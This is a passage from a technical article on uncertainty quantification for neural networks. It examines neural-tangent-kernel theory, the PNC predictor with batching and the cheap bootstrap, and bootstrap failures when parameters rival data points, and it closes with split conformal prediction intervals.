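Researchers later found exceptions for narrower problems. Tony Cai, Low and Yin Xia showed that intervals can adapt if the function is known to be monotone or convex. Evarist Giné and Richard Nickl built adaptive confidence bands for densities that are about equally rough at every scale, which rules out a nearly flat function with one tiny peak. In 2014, Cai, Low and Zongming Ma relaxed the goal by allowing a band to miss the function on a small set of inputs. Requiring only average coverage relaxes the goal in a similar way, since missing a narrow peak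 hardly changes the average.

Because of this limit, the theorems for neural networks need their assumptions about smoothness. Meng and Li's subsample size, Wu and Politis's block size and the network size in the theorem of Madrid Padilla and colleagues all depend on how smooth f is. Tuning these sizes on the data can give accurate predictions, because estimates, unlike intervals, can adapt to unknown smoothness. But if the tuned interval becomes as short as a very smooth f would allow, its coverage must be too low for some rougher f that the data cannot rule out.

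This is consistent with a theorem in which coverage tends to 95% for each fixed f, because the required sample size can depend on f. At any given n, some f may have a peak too small to detect. A guarantee at a known sample size needs an explicit limit on how rough f can be, and that limit has to come from knowledge of the problem. In the example above, raising the steepest permitted slope from 10 to 100 makes the minimum average interval length 2.2 times as large.

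## Theorems for very wide networks

The bootstrap theorems either assume that training succeeds or bound its error without describing it. For very wide networks, an explicit formula gives the function that training produces. The formula shows how the random starting weights affect the prediction, and Huang and colleagues use it to remove that effect with one extra training run.

### A trained network as a kernel regression

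A small training step that raises the network's output at x′ also changes its output at x, by an amount proportional to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ),

the inner product of the two gradients with respect to the weights θ. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced this function in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. In a network of ordinary size, it depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. With suitable scaling of the weights, both effects vanish as the width goes to infinity. Each weight then moves so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. This approximation is linear in the weights but not in x.

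Least squares has a closed-form solution for a model that is linear in its weights. Let s(x) be the network's output before training, X the training inputs and y their outcomes. Huang and colleagues minimise the mean squared error plus a penalty, λ times the squared distance of the weights from their starting values. They assume infinite width and gradient flow, a continuous-time version of gradient descent, on the full data set until convergence. The trained network is then

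f̂(x) = s(x) + a(x)·(y − s(X)), where a(x) = K(x, X)[K(X, X) + nλI]⁻¹.

The vector a(x) has one coefficient for each training point. Apart from s, this is kernel ridge regression, a standard smoothing method. It fits the difference between the outcomes and the initial function, and the initial function is then added back.

Rearranging the formula separates the data from the random start:

f̂(x) = a(x)·y + [s(x) − a(x)·s(X)].

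The first term does not depend on the starting weights, and the bracket does not depend on the outcomes. The training variance is therefore the variance of the bracket over random starts,

V_T = C(x, x) − 2a(x)C(X, x) + a(x)C(X, X)a(x)ᵀ,

where C is the covariance of the initial function. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give this formula for training without a penalty.

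In this regime, the spread of a deep ensemble depends on the training inputs but not on the outcomes. Making the noise ten times as large would multiply the part of the data variance that comes from noise by 100 but leave the spread unchanged. Without a penalty, every network fits the observed outcomes exactly, noise included, so the spread is zero at every training input.

### Cancelling the random start

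Setting y = 0 in the formula leaves only the bracket, so a second network can compute it. This is the idea behind the procedural-noise-correcting (PNC) predictor of Huang and colleagues:

1. Draw random starting weights and train a network on the data.
2. Return to the same starting weights and train an auxiliary network with every outcome set to zero.
3. Subtract the auxiliary network's prediction from the first network's prediction.

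The average initial output is zero under the usual random initialization. If the average is not zero, the procedure uses that average as the auxiliary outcome in step 2 and adds it back at the end.

Suppose there is one training point x₁ with outcome 1, and a(x) = 0.5. Two different starts give the same corrected prediction:

| s(x) | s(x₁) | Trained network | Auxiliary network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
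| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2 | −0.1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.3 | 0.5 |

The difference a(x)·y is exactly the average of infinitely many networks trained on the same data. An ordinary ensemble of M networks still has a training variance of V_T/M.

Mirrored initialization makes the initial output zero by training the scaled difference of two networks that start from identical random weights. This doubles the size of the network but avoids a second training run. Setting all the starting weights to zero would not work, because the formula requires random weights.

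Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, show that removing the initial function also improves accuracy. A very wide network with an ordinary random start has to correct for a rough initial function. They prove that, for inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional sphere, the network's squared error shrinks no faster than n^(−3/(d + 3)), even if f is very smooth. For d = 10, this is n^(−0.23). Averaging five networks divides the extra error by about five but doesn't change the rate.

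The cancellation seems to work well in the simulations of Huang and colleagues, whose networks had 32 hidden units per layer for every training point. With 16 inputs and 1,024 data points, the mean squared error, in units of 0.0001, was 31.6 for a single network and 7.4 for the PNC predictor. If the correction removes all of the training variance, that variance is the difference, 24.2. An ensemble of five should then have an error of 7.4 + 24.2/5 = 12.2, and an ensemble of two should have 19.5. The measured errors were 12.0 and 19.1.

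### A central limit theorem for a different target

The PNC predictor is a kernel ridge regression, for which a central limit theorem already exists. Huang and colleagues use it to show that, at infinite width,

√n (f̂_PNC(x) − h\*(x)) → N(0, σ²(x)) as n → ∞.

The target h\* is not the regression function f. Huang and colleagues require the penalty to approach a positive limit λ₀, and h\* is what ridge regression with that penalty would return with unlimited data. The kernel splits f into components, and each component has an eigenvalue μ, which is generally smaller for rougher components. The share of each component that remains in h\* is

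μ / (μ + λ₀).

With λ₀ = 0.01, h\* retains 99% of a component with eigenvalue μ = 1, half of one with μ = 0.01, and 1% of one with μ = 0.0001. A sharp peak in f consists largely of components with small eigenvalues, so it is flatter in h\*.

The gap between h\* and f is a bias that does not shrink as n grows, while the standard error shrinks. So at any x where h\* and f differ, coverage of f(x) falls towards zero, even as coverage of h\*(x) tends to 95%.

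Huang and colleagues recommend a very small penalty, which makes the gap negligible, and use λ = 10⁻¹⁰ in their simulations. But in the theorem the limiting penalty stays fixed as n grows, so the data points eventually far outnumber the components that the penalty leaves mostly intact. For a ReLU network with two inputs, the eigenvalues fall roughly like j^(−3/2), so about 4.6 million of them exceed 10⁻¹⁰, ignoring constants. The simulations have at most 1,024 data points, so the fit nearly interpolates the data, which is far from the situation the theorem describes.

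The intervals can cover f itself only if the penalty goes to zero. *Kernel Ridge Regression Inference* (2023) points out that the usual central limit theorems do not apply then, and constructs bootstrap confidence bands that do not rely on them. These bands could in principle apply to the PNC predictor, since it is a kernel ridge regression at infinite width. However, constructing them reuses the inverse of an n × n kernel matrix, which Huang and colleagues want to avoid computing.

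The central limit theorem also requires a kernel with more than d/2 continuous derivatives. The NTK of a ReLU network has a kink at x = x′, so it does not have even one continuous derivative. The simulations use ReLU networks, so they do not meet the theorem's stated conditions. A smooth activation function such as tanh would avoid this problem.

### Intervals from a handful of networks

Huang and colleagues derive an infinitesimal jackknife estimate of the unknown variance σ²(x), but this too requires inverting the kernel matrix. Their stated interval divides the estimated standard deviation by n, which is a misprint, since the proof shows that the divisor is √n. For large data sets, they recommend two methods that need no variance formula.

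Batching splits the data into m separate batches and computes a PNC prediction from each. The 95% interval is the average of the m predictions plus or minus t·S/√m, where S is their standard deviation and t is the 97.5% quantile of the t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This is essentially the basic interval of Wu and Politis, who used 38 blocks. The t quantile allows for the error in S, so two batches are enough in principle.

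Each batch has its own random start, so S also includes any training variance that the auxiliary networks do not remove. Batching can therefore work without the correction. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021), an earlier draft of this work, uses batching to estimate the variance of an ordinary deep ensemble. It shows that each batch should train a single network rather than another ensemble.

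In the house-price example, the data variance is 64 and the training variance is 36, so an ensemble of five networks has a variance of 64 + 36/5 = 71.2. A single network trained on one batch, a fifth of the data, has a variance of 5 × 64 + 36 = 356, and the average of five such networks, one per batch, has a variance of 356/5 = 71.2. Training an ensemble of five on each batch would instead give 65.4, which is too small. These calculations assume that data variance is inversely proportional to sample size and that training variance does not depend on sample size.

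The cheap bootstrap keeps the full sample size. Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, computes the original estimate f̂ and R refits f̂\*₁, …, f̂\*_R on ordinary bootstrap samples. The interval is

f̂ ± t·S, where S² = (1/R) Σ (f̂\*_r − f̂)²,

and t has R degrees of freedom. S measures deviations from the original estimate, not from the average of the refits, so it is defined even for R = 1.

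The t quantile works for so few refits because of a consequence of bootstrap consistency. In large samples, the deviation f̂\*_r − f̂ has the same normal distribution whatever data set was drawn. It therefore contains no information about the original error, and the two are independent. With Z₀, …, Z_R as independent standard normal variables, the original error divided by S approaches

σZ₀ / √((σ²/R) Σ Z_r²), summed over r = 1, …, R.

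The unknown σ cancels, and what remains has exactly a t distribution with R degrees of freedom.

One resample is enough for a valid interval. With the PNC correction, this takes four training runs, because the original data and the resample each need a main and an auxiliary network. The 95% interval is the original prediction plus or minus 12.7 times its difference from the refit, where 12.7 is the 97.5% quantile of the t distribution with one degree of freedom. If the original prediction is 300 and the refit gives 307, the interval is 300 ± 12.7 × 7, or about 211 to 389. If the refit gives 301, the interval is about 287 to 313. Coverage is correct on average over all possible outcomes, but the length of any one interval depends largely on chance.

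The table shows how quickly the intervals narrow with more resamples. The average half-widths are Lam's large-sample values, in units of the true standard error. The last column compares them with 1.96, the half-width when the standard error is known.

| Resamples | Training runs with the PNC correction | t quantile | Average half-width | Excess over 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12.71 | 10.14 | 417% |
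| 2 | 6 | 4.30 | 3.81 | 95% |
| 4 | 10 | 2.78 | 2.61 | 33% |
| 10 | 22 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 11% |
| 20 | 42 | 2.09 | 2.06 | 5% |

Lam tested the cheap bootstrap on a problem without networks, estimating a quantile of an exponential distribution from 100 observations. Nominal 95% intervals had 92% coverage with one resample and 94% with 50, and the intervals from 50 resamples were about a fifth as long. With two resamples, coverage was 93%, compared with 67% for the ordinary interval of ±1.96 bootstrap standard errors.

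The cheap bootstrap reduces computation, but it still requires the estimate to be asymptotically normal and the bootstrap to be consistent. These conditions can fail when a model has about as many parameters as data points, or more.

### Simulated coverage

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with four batches and four resamples. In the main simulations, the inputs were uniform between 0 and 0.2, f was the sum of their sines, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001. They used 2, 4, 8 or 16 inputs and 128 to 1,024 data points, and repeated each of the 16 settings 100 times. They checked coverage at one test point, where every input equaled 0.1.

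| Method | Coverage at nominal 95% | Coverage at nominal 90% |
|---|---|---|
| PNC with batching | 95–99% | 92–96% |
| PNC with cheap bootstrap | 97–100% | 94–99% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86–99% | 80–97% |

With 100 repetitions, each coverage figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so 95% and 98% are hard to tell apart in a single setting. Averaged over the 16 settings, coverage at the nominal 95% level was 97.3% for batching and 98.7% for the cheap bootstrap. If the settings are independent, these averages have a standard error of about half a percentage point. Both methods therefore gave intervals somewhat wider than necessary.

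The problem was also easy. The sine function is almost a straight line between 0 and 0.2, and the test point lies at the centre of the data. Noise probably contributed little to the variation. With two inputs and 1,024 data points, the batching intervals had an average half-width of 0.0076, which implies a standard error of about 0.0026, larger than the noise in a single observation. Most of the variation must have come from which inputs were drawn or from the remaining effect of the random initialization. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about coverage with noisy data.

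The interval widths also conflict with the large-sample theory. The average half-width should be 2.93 standard errors with four batches and 2.61 for the cheap bootstrap with four resamples. The cheap bootstrap's intervals should therefore be 11% shorter, but they were 25% to 56% longer. In a second set of simulations, with the function x·sin(x) summed over the inputs, they were 2.8 to 4.9 times as long. Coverage was still 94% to 100% for both methods. One possible cause of the extra width is that a bootstrap sample omits about 37% of the data points, which can greatly affect a fit that nearly interpolates. The coverage figures therefore do not show that the theorem's approximation is accurate at these sample sizes.

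Huang and colleagues also tested both methods on three real data sets, covering Boston house prices, concrete strength and building energy. They treated the recorded outcomes as the true function and added new noise in each of 40 repetitions. Coverage at the nominal 95% level was 97.5% to 100% for batching and 92.5% to 100% for the cheap bootstrap. The inputs stayed the same in every repetition, but both methods account for variation from random inputs. This mismatch can make intervals too wide, as Heskes warned about the pairs bootstrap. It may explain why batching's coverage was close to 100%.

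### Finite width

Huang and colleagues do not account for the error due to finite width, and say their results can be viewed as applying to linearised networks. In a network of finite width, the kernel depends on the random initialisation. Kobayashi and colleagues show that this dependence adds terms to the training variance that shrink in proportion to 1/width. An auxiliary network with the same initialisation removes the initial function but not the randomness of the kernel. Without a penalty, the corrected prediction is a_θ(x)·y, where the coefficients a_θ(x) still vary from one initialisation to another.

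Batching includes this variation in S. The cheap bootstrap counts it twice, the same problem that Arie and Gorfine corrected in the pairs bootstrap. The double counting lengthens the intervals by at most 41%, so it cannot explain the largest differences in the simulations.

If the width is 32n, the remaining variance may shrink like 1/n, as fast as the data variance, and so never become negligible by comparison. This also weakens one piece of evidence for the theory. Huang and colleagues point out that their intervals shrink like 1/√n, as the central limit theorem predicts, but they widened the networks as they added data, so error from finite width would shrink at the same rate.

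*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) gives a formula for a sufficient width. For a tanh network and inputs of length one, the standard version is

width = 2 log(4n/δ) · (8n² + (4/3)nt) / t²,

where t is the permitted error in the kernel matrix, measured by its largest singular value, and δ is the probability of exceeding it. For n = 1,000, t = 10 and δ = 0.05, the result is about 1.8 million hidden units, compared with 32,000 under the rule of Huang and colleagues. A sharper variance bound from the same paper can lower this number. The formula gives a sufficient width, so narrower networks may also work, but it covers only the kernel at the start of training.

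### Early stopping, mini-batches and feature learning

If training stops early, an auxiliary network trained for the same length of time still cancels the initial function. Chen and colleagues prove that a very wide network stays close to its kernel version throughout training. The prediction at time t has the same form as before, with coefficients a_t(x) that depend on t but not on the starting weights. However, the central limit theorem assumes training to convergence, and early stopping adds bias, much as a penalty does.

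Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of data at each step, is similar. In a linearised network, the difference between two runs with the same start and the same sequence of batches does not depend on the initial function, but it can depend on the sequence of batches if training ends before convergence. Huang and colleagues exclude this source of variance by assuming gradient flow on the full data set.

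Feature learning is a more serious departure from the NTK limit, in which the gradients stay fixed and the network therefore cannot adapt its internal features to the outcomes. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) describes such adaptation as crucial to explaining why deep networks outperform kernel methods. The results of Chen and colleagues also suggest that the limit describes real networks poorly. For 784 inputs, as in small images of handwritten digits, their rate for an ordinary random start is n^(−3/787). At that rate, halving the squared error would take about 10⁷⁹ times as much data, which is clearly not how real networks behave.

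When features adapt to the outcomes, the auxiliary network learns different features from the main one, because its outcomes are all zero. Suppose the kernel at the end of training describes each network well, with coefficients a_y(x) for the main network and a₀(x) for the auxiliary one. Their difference is then

a_y(x)·y − [a_y(x) − a₀(x)]·s(X).

The second term depends on the random start and no longer vanishes. The first term is no longer linear in the outcomes, because a_y(x) depends on them, so the central limit theorem for kernel ridge regression does not apply either.

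A different scaling of the weights allows infinitely wide networks to learn features. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) shows that, under this scaling, the variance of the initial output is proportional to 1/width, so the output goes to zero as width grows. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* reports that the training variance also falls in inverse proportion to width. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks in the Lazy and Rich* (2022) finds that most of the gap between finite and infinite networks is variance over random starts. In this regime, a wider network or a larger ensemble can reduce the training variance without an auxiliary network. Neither removes the data variance, and these results provide no confidence interval for it.

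### Recent methods based on the kernel

Recent work on the NTK of trained, finite networks mostly has a Bayesian aim. In *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) linearise a network around its trained weights instead of its starting weights. They add random perturbations with standard deviation γ to the trained weights and retrain the linear model from each perturbed start. Training is faster than for a deep ensemble because every run starts close to a solution.

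If the linearised model can fit the data exactly, retraining removes the part of a perturbation that affects the fit at the training inputs and leaves the rest. The variance of the resulting predictions at x is

γ²[K(x, x) − K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹K(X, x)].

This is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions), computed as if the outcomes had no noise. It is zero at every training input and proportional to γ², which the user chooses. Like the spread of a very wide deep ensemble, it includes no variance from noise in the outcomes. It can indicate where data are sparse, but its derivation gives no reason to expect an interval based on it to cover f(x) 95% of the time.

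*AdaptNTK* (2026) also uses the kernel of a trained network as a Gaussian-process covariance, to choose new training data for networks that predict the energies of molecules and materials. Choosing data mainly requires ranking candidate inputs by uncertainty, so a variance that is wrong by a constant factor can still be useful, but it would give confidence intervals the wrong coverage.

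## Exact calculations in models with about as many parameters as data points

The cheap bootstrap of Huang and colleagues requires the ordinary bootstrap to be consistent. This is most doubtful when a model has about as many parameters as data points, or more. For linear models in this situation, statisticians can calculate each resampling method's variance estimate and compare it with the true variance.

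### Why study linear models

A random-feature model is a network with fixed, random hidden weights, so training changes only the last layer. Its output is linear in the trained weights, like that of a very wide network close to its initial weights. Ordinary linear regression is even simpler because it uses the inputs as features.

Like large networks, these models can usually fit the data exactly, including the noise, once they have more trained weights than data points. Near this threshold their predictions become very unstable, and neural networks can show a similar peak in error.

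Unlike neural networks, linear models don't learn features, and their least-squares loss has no suboptimal local minima. Most of the calculations below also assume normally distributed inputs that vary equally in every direction. The percentages therefore don't carry over to any particular network. But a method that fails in linear regression with normal data cannot have a guarantee that covers all overparameterised models.

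### Resampling moves the threshold

A pairs-bootstrap sample contains on average 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the distinct data points. Repeated points get more weight but add no new information. With 1.5 data points per parameter, a resample has on average about 1.5 × 0.63 = 0.95 distinct points per parameter. The original least-squares fit is unique and leaves residuals, but infinitely many refits can pass exactly through all the resampled points.

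El Karoui and Purdom (2018), in *Can We Trust the Bootstrap in High-dimensions?*, studied the bootstrap in linear regression with more data points than parameters, but not many more. They conclude that bootstrapping the input-output pairs makes little statistical sense when there are fewer than 1.58 data points per parameter.

### Regression without a penalty

Let d be the number of inputs, which is also the number of parameters. El Karoui and Purdom ask only for a good confidence interval for one coefficient, but even then, one of the two common bootstraps gives intervals that are too narrow and the other gives intervals that are too wide.

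The residual bootstrap understates the variance. Least squares uses d parameters to bring the fit closer to the data, so the average squared residual is only (1 − d/n) times the noise variance, and the bootstrap's variance estimate is too small by the same factor.

The pairs bootstrap overstates the variance, because its refits have fewer distinct points and are closer to the threshold. For normal inputs, El Karoui and Purdom derive the expected bootstrap variance. Write κ = d/n, and let w be the number of times a given point appears in a resample, which approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. In units where the true variance is κ/(1 − κ), the bootstrap reports

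κ / (1 − κ − E[1/(1 + cw)²]) − 1/(1 − κ), where c solves E[1/(1 + cw)] = 1 − κ.

At κ = 0.5, c is about 2.8 and the expectation is about 0.398. The bootstrap estimate of the variance is then 0.5/0.102 − 2, or about 2.9, while the true variance is 1.

The jackknife also overstates the variance, by a factor of 1/(1 − d/n). The table shows these factors and, in brackets, the coverage they imply for a 95% interval of ±1.96 standard errors.

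| d/n | Residual bootstrap | Pairs bootstrap | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 (94%) | 1.03 (95%) | 1.11 (96%) |
| 0.3 | 0.70 (90%) | 1.3 (98%) | 1.43 (98%) |
| 0.5 | 0.50 (83%) | 2.9 (99.9%) | 2.00 (99%) |

Simulations with 500 data points gave similar results. Residual-bootstrap intervals missed the true coefficient 10–15% of the time at d/n = 0.3 and about 20% at 0.5. At 0.5, pairs-bootstrap intervals almost never missed, but they were 80% wider than necessary. They were up to 3.5 times the correct width when some data points had much larger inputs than others.

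Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression*, find the same directions as El Karoui and Purdom, although they reverse them when summarising earlier research.

### Repairs that need to know the inputs

For least squares, an easy way to repair the residual bootstrap is to divide each residual by √(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ measures the influence of point i on its own fitted value. This restores the correct noise variance. The analogous correction did not help when El Karoui and Purdom replaced squared error with a loss less sensitive to outliers. Resampling rescaled leave-one-out errors worked better, with an error rate of about 7% even when some points had unusually large inputs.

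The pairs bootstrap is harder to repair. El Karoui and Purdom gave each point the weight 1 − a + aw and chose a to produce the correct variance. At d/n = 0.5 the right value of a is 0.92, and using 0.95 instead makes the variance about 30% too large. The right value also depends on the distribution of the inputs, and the bootstrap is supposed to work without knowledge of that distribution.

*Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (Liang and Ma, 2026) draws new input-output pairs from a diffusion model trained on the data. Liang and Ma prove that, when n > d, the resulting variance estimate is consistent even if d grows in proportion to n. The proof requires normally distributed noise, a well-behaved input distribution, and a diffusion model that learns accurately at every noise level.

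Liang and Ma also construct distributions that approach the true one in Wasserstein distance while the bootstrap variance goes to infinity. A few nearly singular resamples are enough to make the variance diverge, and they barely affect the distance. Closeness in Wasserstein distance was also too weak to guarantee coverage for Deep Bootstrap. Training the diffusion model on residuals alone does not help, because the residuals have already lost part of the noise.

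### Ridge regression on both sides of the threshold

Clarté and colleagues add a penalty and allow fewer data points than parameters. In their main setting, the outcome is a linear function f(x) of d independent normal inputs, plus normal noise. The inputs are scaled so that f(x) and the noise each have variance 1. Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients. Both n and d go to infinity while n/d stays fixed.

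Each resampling method amounts to a random weighting of the data. The weights are Poisson for the pairs bootstrap and 0 or 1 for subsampling, and the jackknife is the limit of subsampling as the omitted share goes to zero. The reported variance per coefficient is then

(average squared length of a refit's coefficient vector − average inner product of two refits' vectors) / d.

The true variance has the same form, with two independent data sets in place of two resamples. In the limit, a small set of equations determines every term. With these inputs, the variance per coefficient also equals the data variance of the prediction, averaged over inputs. The residual bootstrap needs a separate calculation because it keeps the inputs fixed, so its benchmark is the variance for fixed inputs. Simulations with 200 inputs closely matched the theory.

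Without a penalty, the true variance peaks at n = d. The pairs bootstrap estimate of the variance peaks at n/d = 1.58, where the number of distinct points in a resample equals the number of parameters. The table gives the values from the formulas as the penalty goes to zero.

| Data points per parameter | True variance | Pairs-bootstrap variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 16.8 |
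| 1 | infinite | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.31 |

The pairs bootstrap's variance estimate therefore goes from eight times the true variance to a quarter of it. With fewer data points than parameters, the residual bootstrap estimates zero variance, because the model fits the data exactly and leaves no residuals. The jackknife still overestimates the variance, by a factor of two at n/d = 0.5.

### The best penalty is not enough

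Penalties remove the extreme values. The next table applies the formulas of Clarté and colleagues with λ = 1, the penalty that gives the most accurate predictions in this setting. The middle columns show the reported variance as a percentage of the true variance. The last two columns show how often nominal 95% intervals around the fit would contain f(x), averaged over inputs.

| Data points per parameter | Pairs bootstrap | Jackknife | Residual bootstrap | Coverage, true standard error | Coverage, pairs bootstrap |
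|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 111% | 56% | 64% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 62% | 120% | 67% | 83% | 72% |
| 5 | 92% | 115% | 84% | 92% | 91% |
| 10 | 98% | 109% | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Collecting more data does not improve the estimates in any row of this table if the number of parameters grows in proportion. With half a data point per parameter, the pairs bootstrap estimate is 43% of the true variance however large n is, so in this sense the method is inconsistent even with the best penalty. The jackknife estimate is much closer to the true variance, and it is too high rather than too low, which is the safer error.

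As n/d grows, the error relative to the true variance shrinks like (d/n)² for the pairs bootstrap and like d/n for the jackknife and the residual bootstrap. Doubling n/d from 5 to 10 cuts the pairs bootstrap's shortfall from 8% to 2%, but only about halves the errors of the other two methods.

Subsampling looks worst in Clarté and colleagues' list of rates, partly because of how they scale the variance. If each subsample contains a share r of the data, they divide the variance by 1 − r. For large n/d, this gives 1/r times the true variance, so subsamples of half the data give twice the true variance. Multiplying by r as well removes the leading error.

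### The bias that pairs resampling misses

The fifth column of the table shows that even intervals built from the true standard error would not have 95% coverage, because the penalty shrinks the fit towards zero. At n/d = 0.5, the average fit is only 22% of f(x).

The pairs bootstrap cannot usefully correct this bias. At ten data points per parameter, the original fit shrinks f(x) by about 10% on average, while the refits shrink it by only another 0.9 percentage points. The true squared bias falls like (d/n)², but the bootstrap's estimate falls like (d/n)⁴. Clarté and colleagues recommend the jackknife or subsampling for estimating bias.

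Resampling the inputs causes the refits' small extra shrinkage. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) explains this with a single coefficient, which ridge regression multiplies on average by s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of squared inputs. With λ = 1 and s = 1, the factor is 0.5. If resamples have s = 0.5 or s = 1.5 equally often, the factor is 0.33 or 0.6, which averages 0.47. Centring the interval on the average of the refits therefore adds bias.

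### What disagreement measures in a random-feature ensemble

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study a simplified deep ensemble in which every member trains on the same n points but draws its own D random features, with D greater than n. Each member trains without a penalty and uses the smallest coefficients that fit the data exactly.

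They prove that the average of infinitely many such models is the same function as a single, infinitely wide model, f̂_∞(x). The variance between members is therefore

E[(f̂_D(x) − f̂_∞(x))²],

the expected squared change in a member's prediction if it became infinitely wide. This result holds for a broad class of random features, although the proof requires smooth approximations to ReLU instead of ReLU itself.

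Disagreement tracks only part of the error. On a given data set, a member's expected squared error in estimating f(x) is

(f̂_∞(x) − f(x))² + variance between members.

As in any deep ensemble, the disagreement among members does not measure the error they share. Here, this shared error is the first term, which makes up nearly all the error of a large ensemble's average.

If the features are normally distributed, the variance between members has an explicit formula:

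s²(x) · C / (D − n − 1),

where s²(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process and C measures the size of the fitted function. With n = 1,000, raising D from 2,001 to 11,001 divides this variance by ten. An interval based on the spread becomes about a third as wide, while the average of a large ensemble, and hence its error, stays the same.

With normal features, disagreement at least ranks inputs in the same order as s²(x), which is large far from the data. Dern and colleagues show that this need not hold for other features. In an example with ReLU features, six data points and 200 features per member, disagreement and s²(x) had clearly different shapes. This happens because a ReLU unit's outputs at the training inputs can determine its weights, and therefore its output everywhere else, which rules out the independence that the formula requires.

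Their experiments with real networks mostly test accuracy. On 12,000 California housing records, ensembles of three-layer networks had about the same error as single networks with as many parameters as the whole ensemble. This supports the idea that averaging several networks affects error much as widening one does, but it does not test whether disagreement among ensemble members gives valid intervals.

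### Why the wide-network theorem can still hold

Huang and colleagues prove that their intervals have correct asymptotic coverage for networks with far more weights than data points. Clarté and colleagues find that resampling fails when parameters outnumber data points. The two results are compatible because they describe different limits.

| | Huang and colleagues | Clarté and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
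| Number of inputs as n grows | Fixed | Grows in proportion to n |
| Effect of the penalty | Leaves a fixed number of effective parameters | Leaves a number that grows with n |
| Target | The penalised function h\*, not f | True coefficients, with bias and variance calculated separately |

The effective number of parameters is the sum of the influences hᵢ, which are also used to correct the residuals in ordinary regression. It equals d when there is no penalty and n > d. In a very wide network, it approaches the sum of μ/(μ + λ₀) over the eigenvalues μ of the kernel, where λ₀ is the limiting penalty. For example, if the eigenvalues are 1, 2^(−3/2), 3^(−3/2) and so on, and λ₀ = 0.001, the sum is about 240, however many weights the network has. A data set of 100,000 points then has more than 400 points per effective parameter, so the bootstrap can work as it does in classical statistics.

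In Clarté and colleagues' setting, every input direction is equally important, so the penalty cannot discard most of them. At n/d = 0.5 with the best penalty, there are 0.44 effective parameters per data point at every sample size. This is also why the residual bootstrap estimate is 56% of the variance there. The missing share equals the number of effective parameters per data point, which is d/n in regression without a penalty.

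The choice of target explains only part of the difference. If the target were the average fit instead of f(x), the average coverage of the pairs-bootstrap interval at n/d = 0.5 would rise from 45% to about 80%. The remaining shortfall comes from the variance estimate.

Depending on the penalty, a wide network can resemble either the setting of Clarté and colleagues or that of the wide-network theorem. The nearly interpolating fits in Huang and colleagues' simulations are closer to the setting of Clarté and colleagues. For kernel regression, a user can calculate the effective number of parameters from the kernel matrix. If this number is a large fraction of n, the theorem gives little reason to trust a bootstrap interval.

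## Finite-sample guarantees that assume nothing about the network

The bootstrap theorems for networks depend on assumptions that a user can rarely check. A prediction interval for a new observation y needs much weaker ones. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the data points does not change their joint distribution, several methods guarantee average coverage at every sample size and for any network, even a badly trained one. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable.

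### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction trains a network on part of the data and measures its errors on the rest, called the calibration set. Suppose someone trains a house-price network and then tries it on nine other houses. The absolute errors, in thousands of dollars and in order of size, are

4, 9, 13, 18, 26, 31, 40, 55, 72.

The network was not trained on these nine houses or the next one, so the next house's error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors. It has a 20% chance of exceeding 55. If the network predicts 300, the 80% prediction interval is 300 ± 55 and the 90% interval is 300 ± 72. A 95% interval would be infinitely long, because a finite one requires at least 19 calibration points.

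With m calibration points and a nominal level of 1 − α, the half-width is the ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up. Average coverage is then at least 1 − α and, if no two errors are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(m + 1).

The same argument works for other measures of error. Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb (2020), in *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks*, train a network that outputs a lower limit, a median and an upper limit. They measure error as the factor by which the limits' distances from the median must be multiplied for the interval to just reach y. If the outputs are 240, 300 and 400, an outcome of 220 requires a factor of 80/60, or 1.33. The calibrated intervals can be lopsided and can vary in width.

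The guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as inputs. With nine calibration points, a nominal 90% interval has a true coverage below 80% for 13% of calibration sets. With 99 points, this happens for 0.3% of them. Kivaranovic and colleagues also propose a method that limits this risk. It chooses among K candidate settings by their coverage on the calibration set, and the probability that true coverage falls short by more than t is at most K·exp(−2t²m), where m is the number of calibration points. With ten settings, about 1,060 calibration points are needed to keep the probability of a shortfall above 5 percentage points to at most 5%.

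### Calibrating an ensemble

An ensemble can be used to vary the interval's width with the input. One divides each calibration error by s(x), the standard deviation of the members' predictions at that input, and takes the appropriate quantile q of these ratios. The interval is f̂\*(x) ± q·s(x), where f̂\* is the ensemble average. The rank argument still holds because s does not depend on the calibration outcomes.

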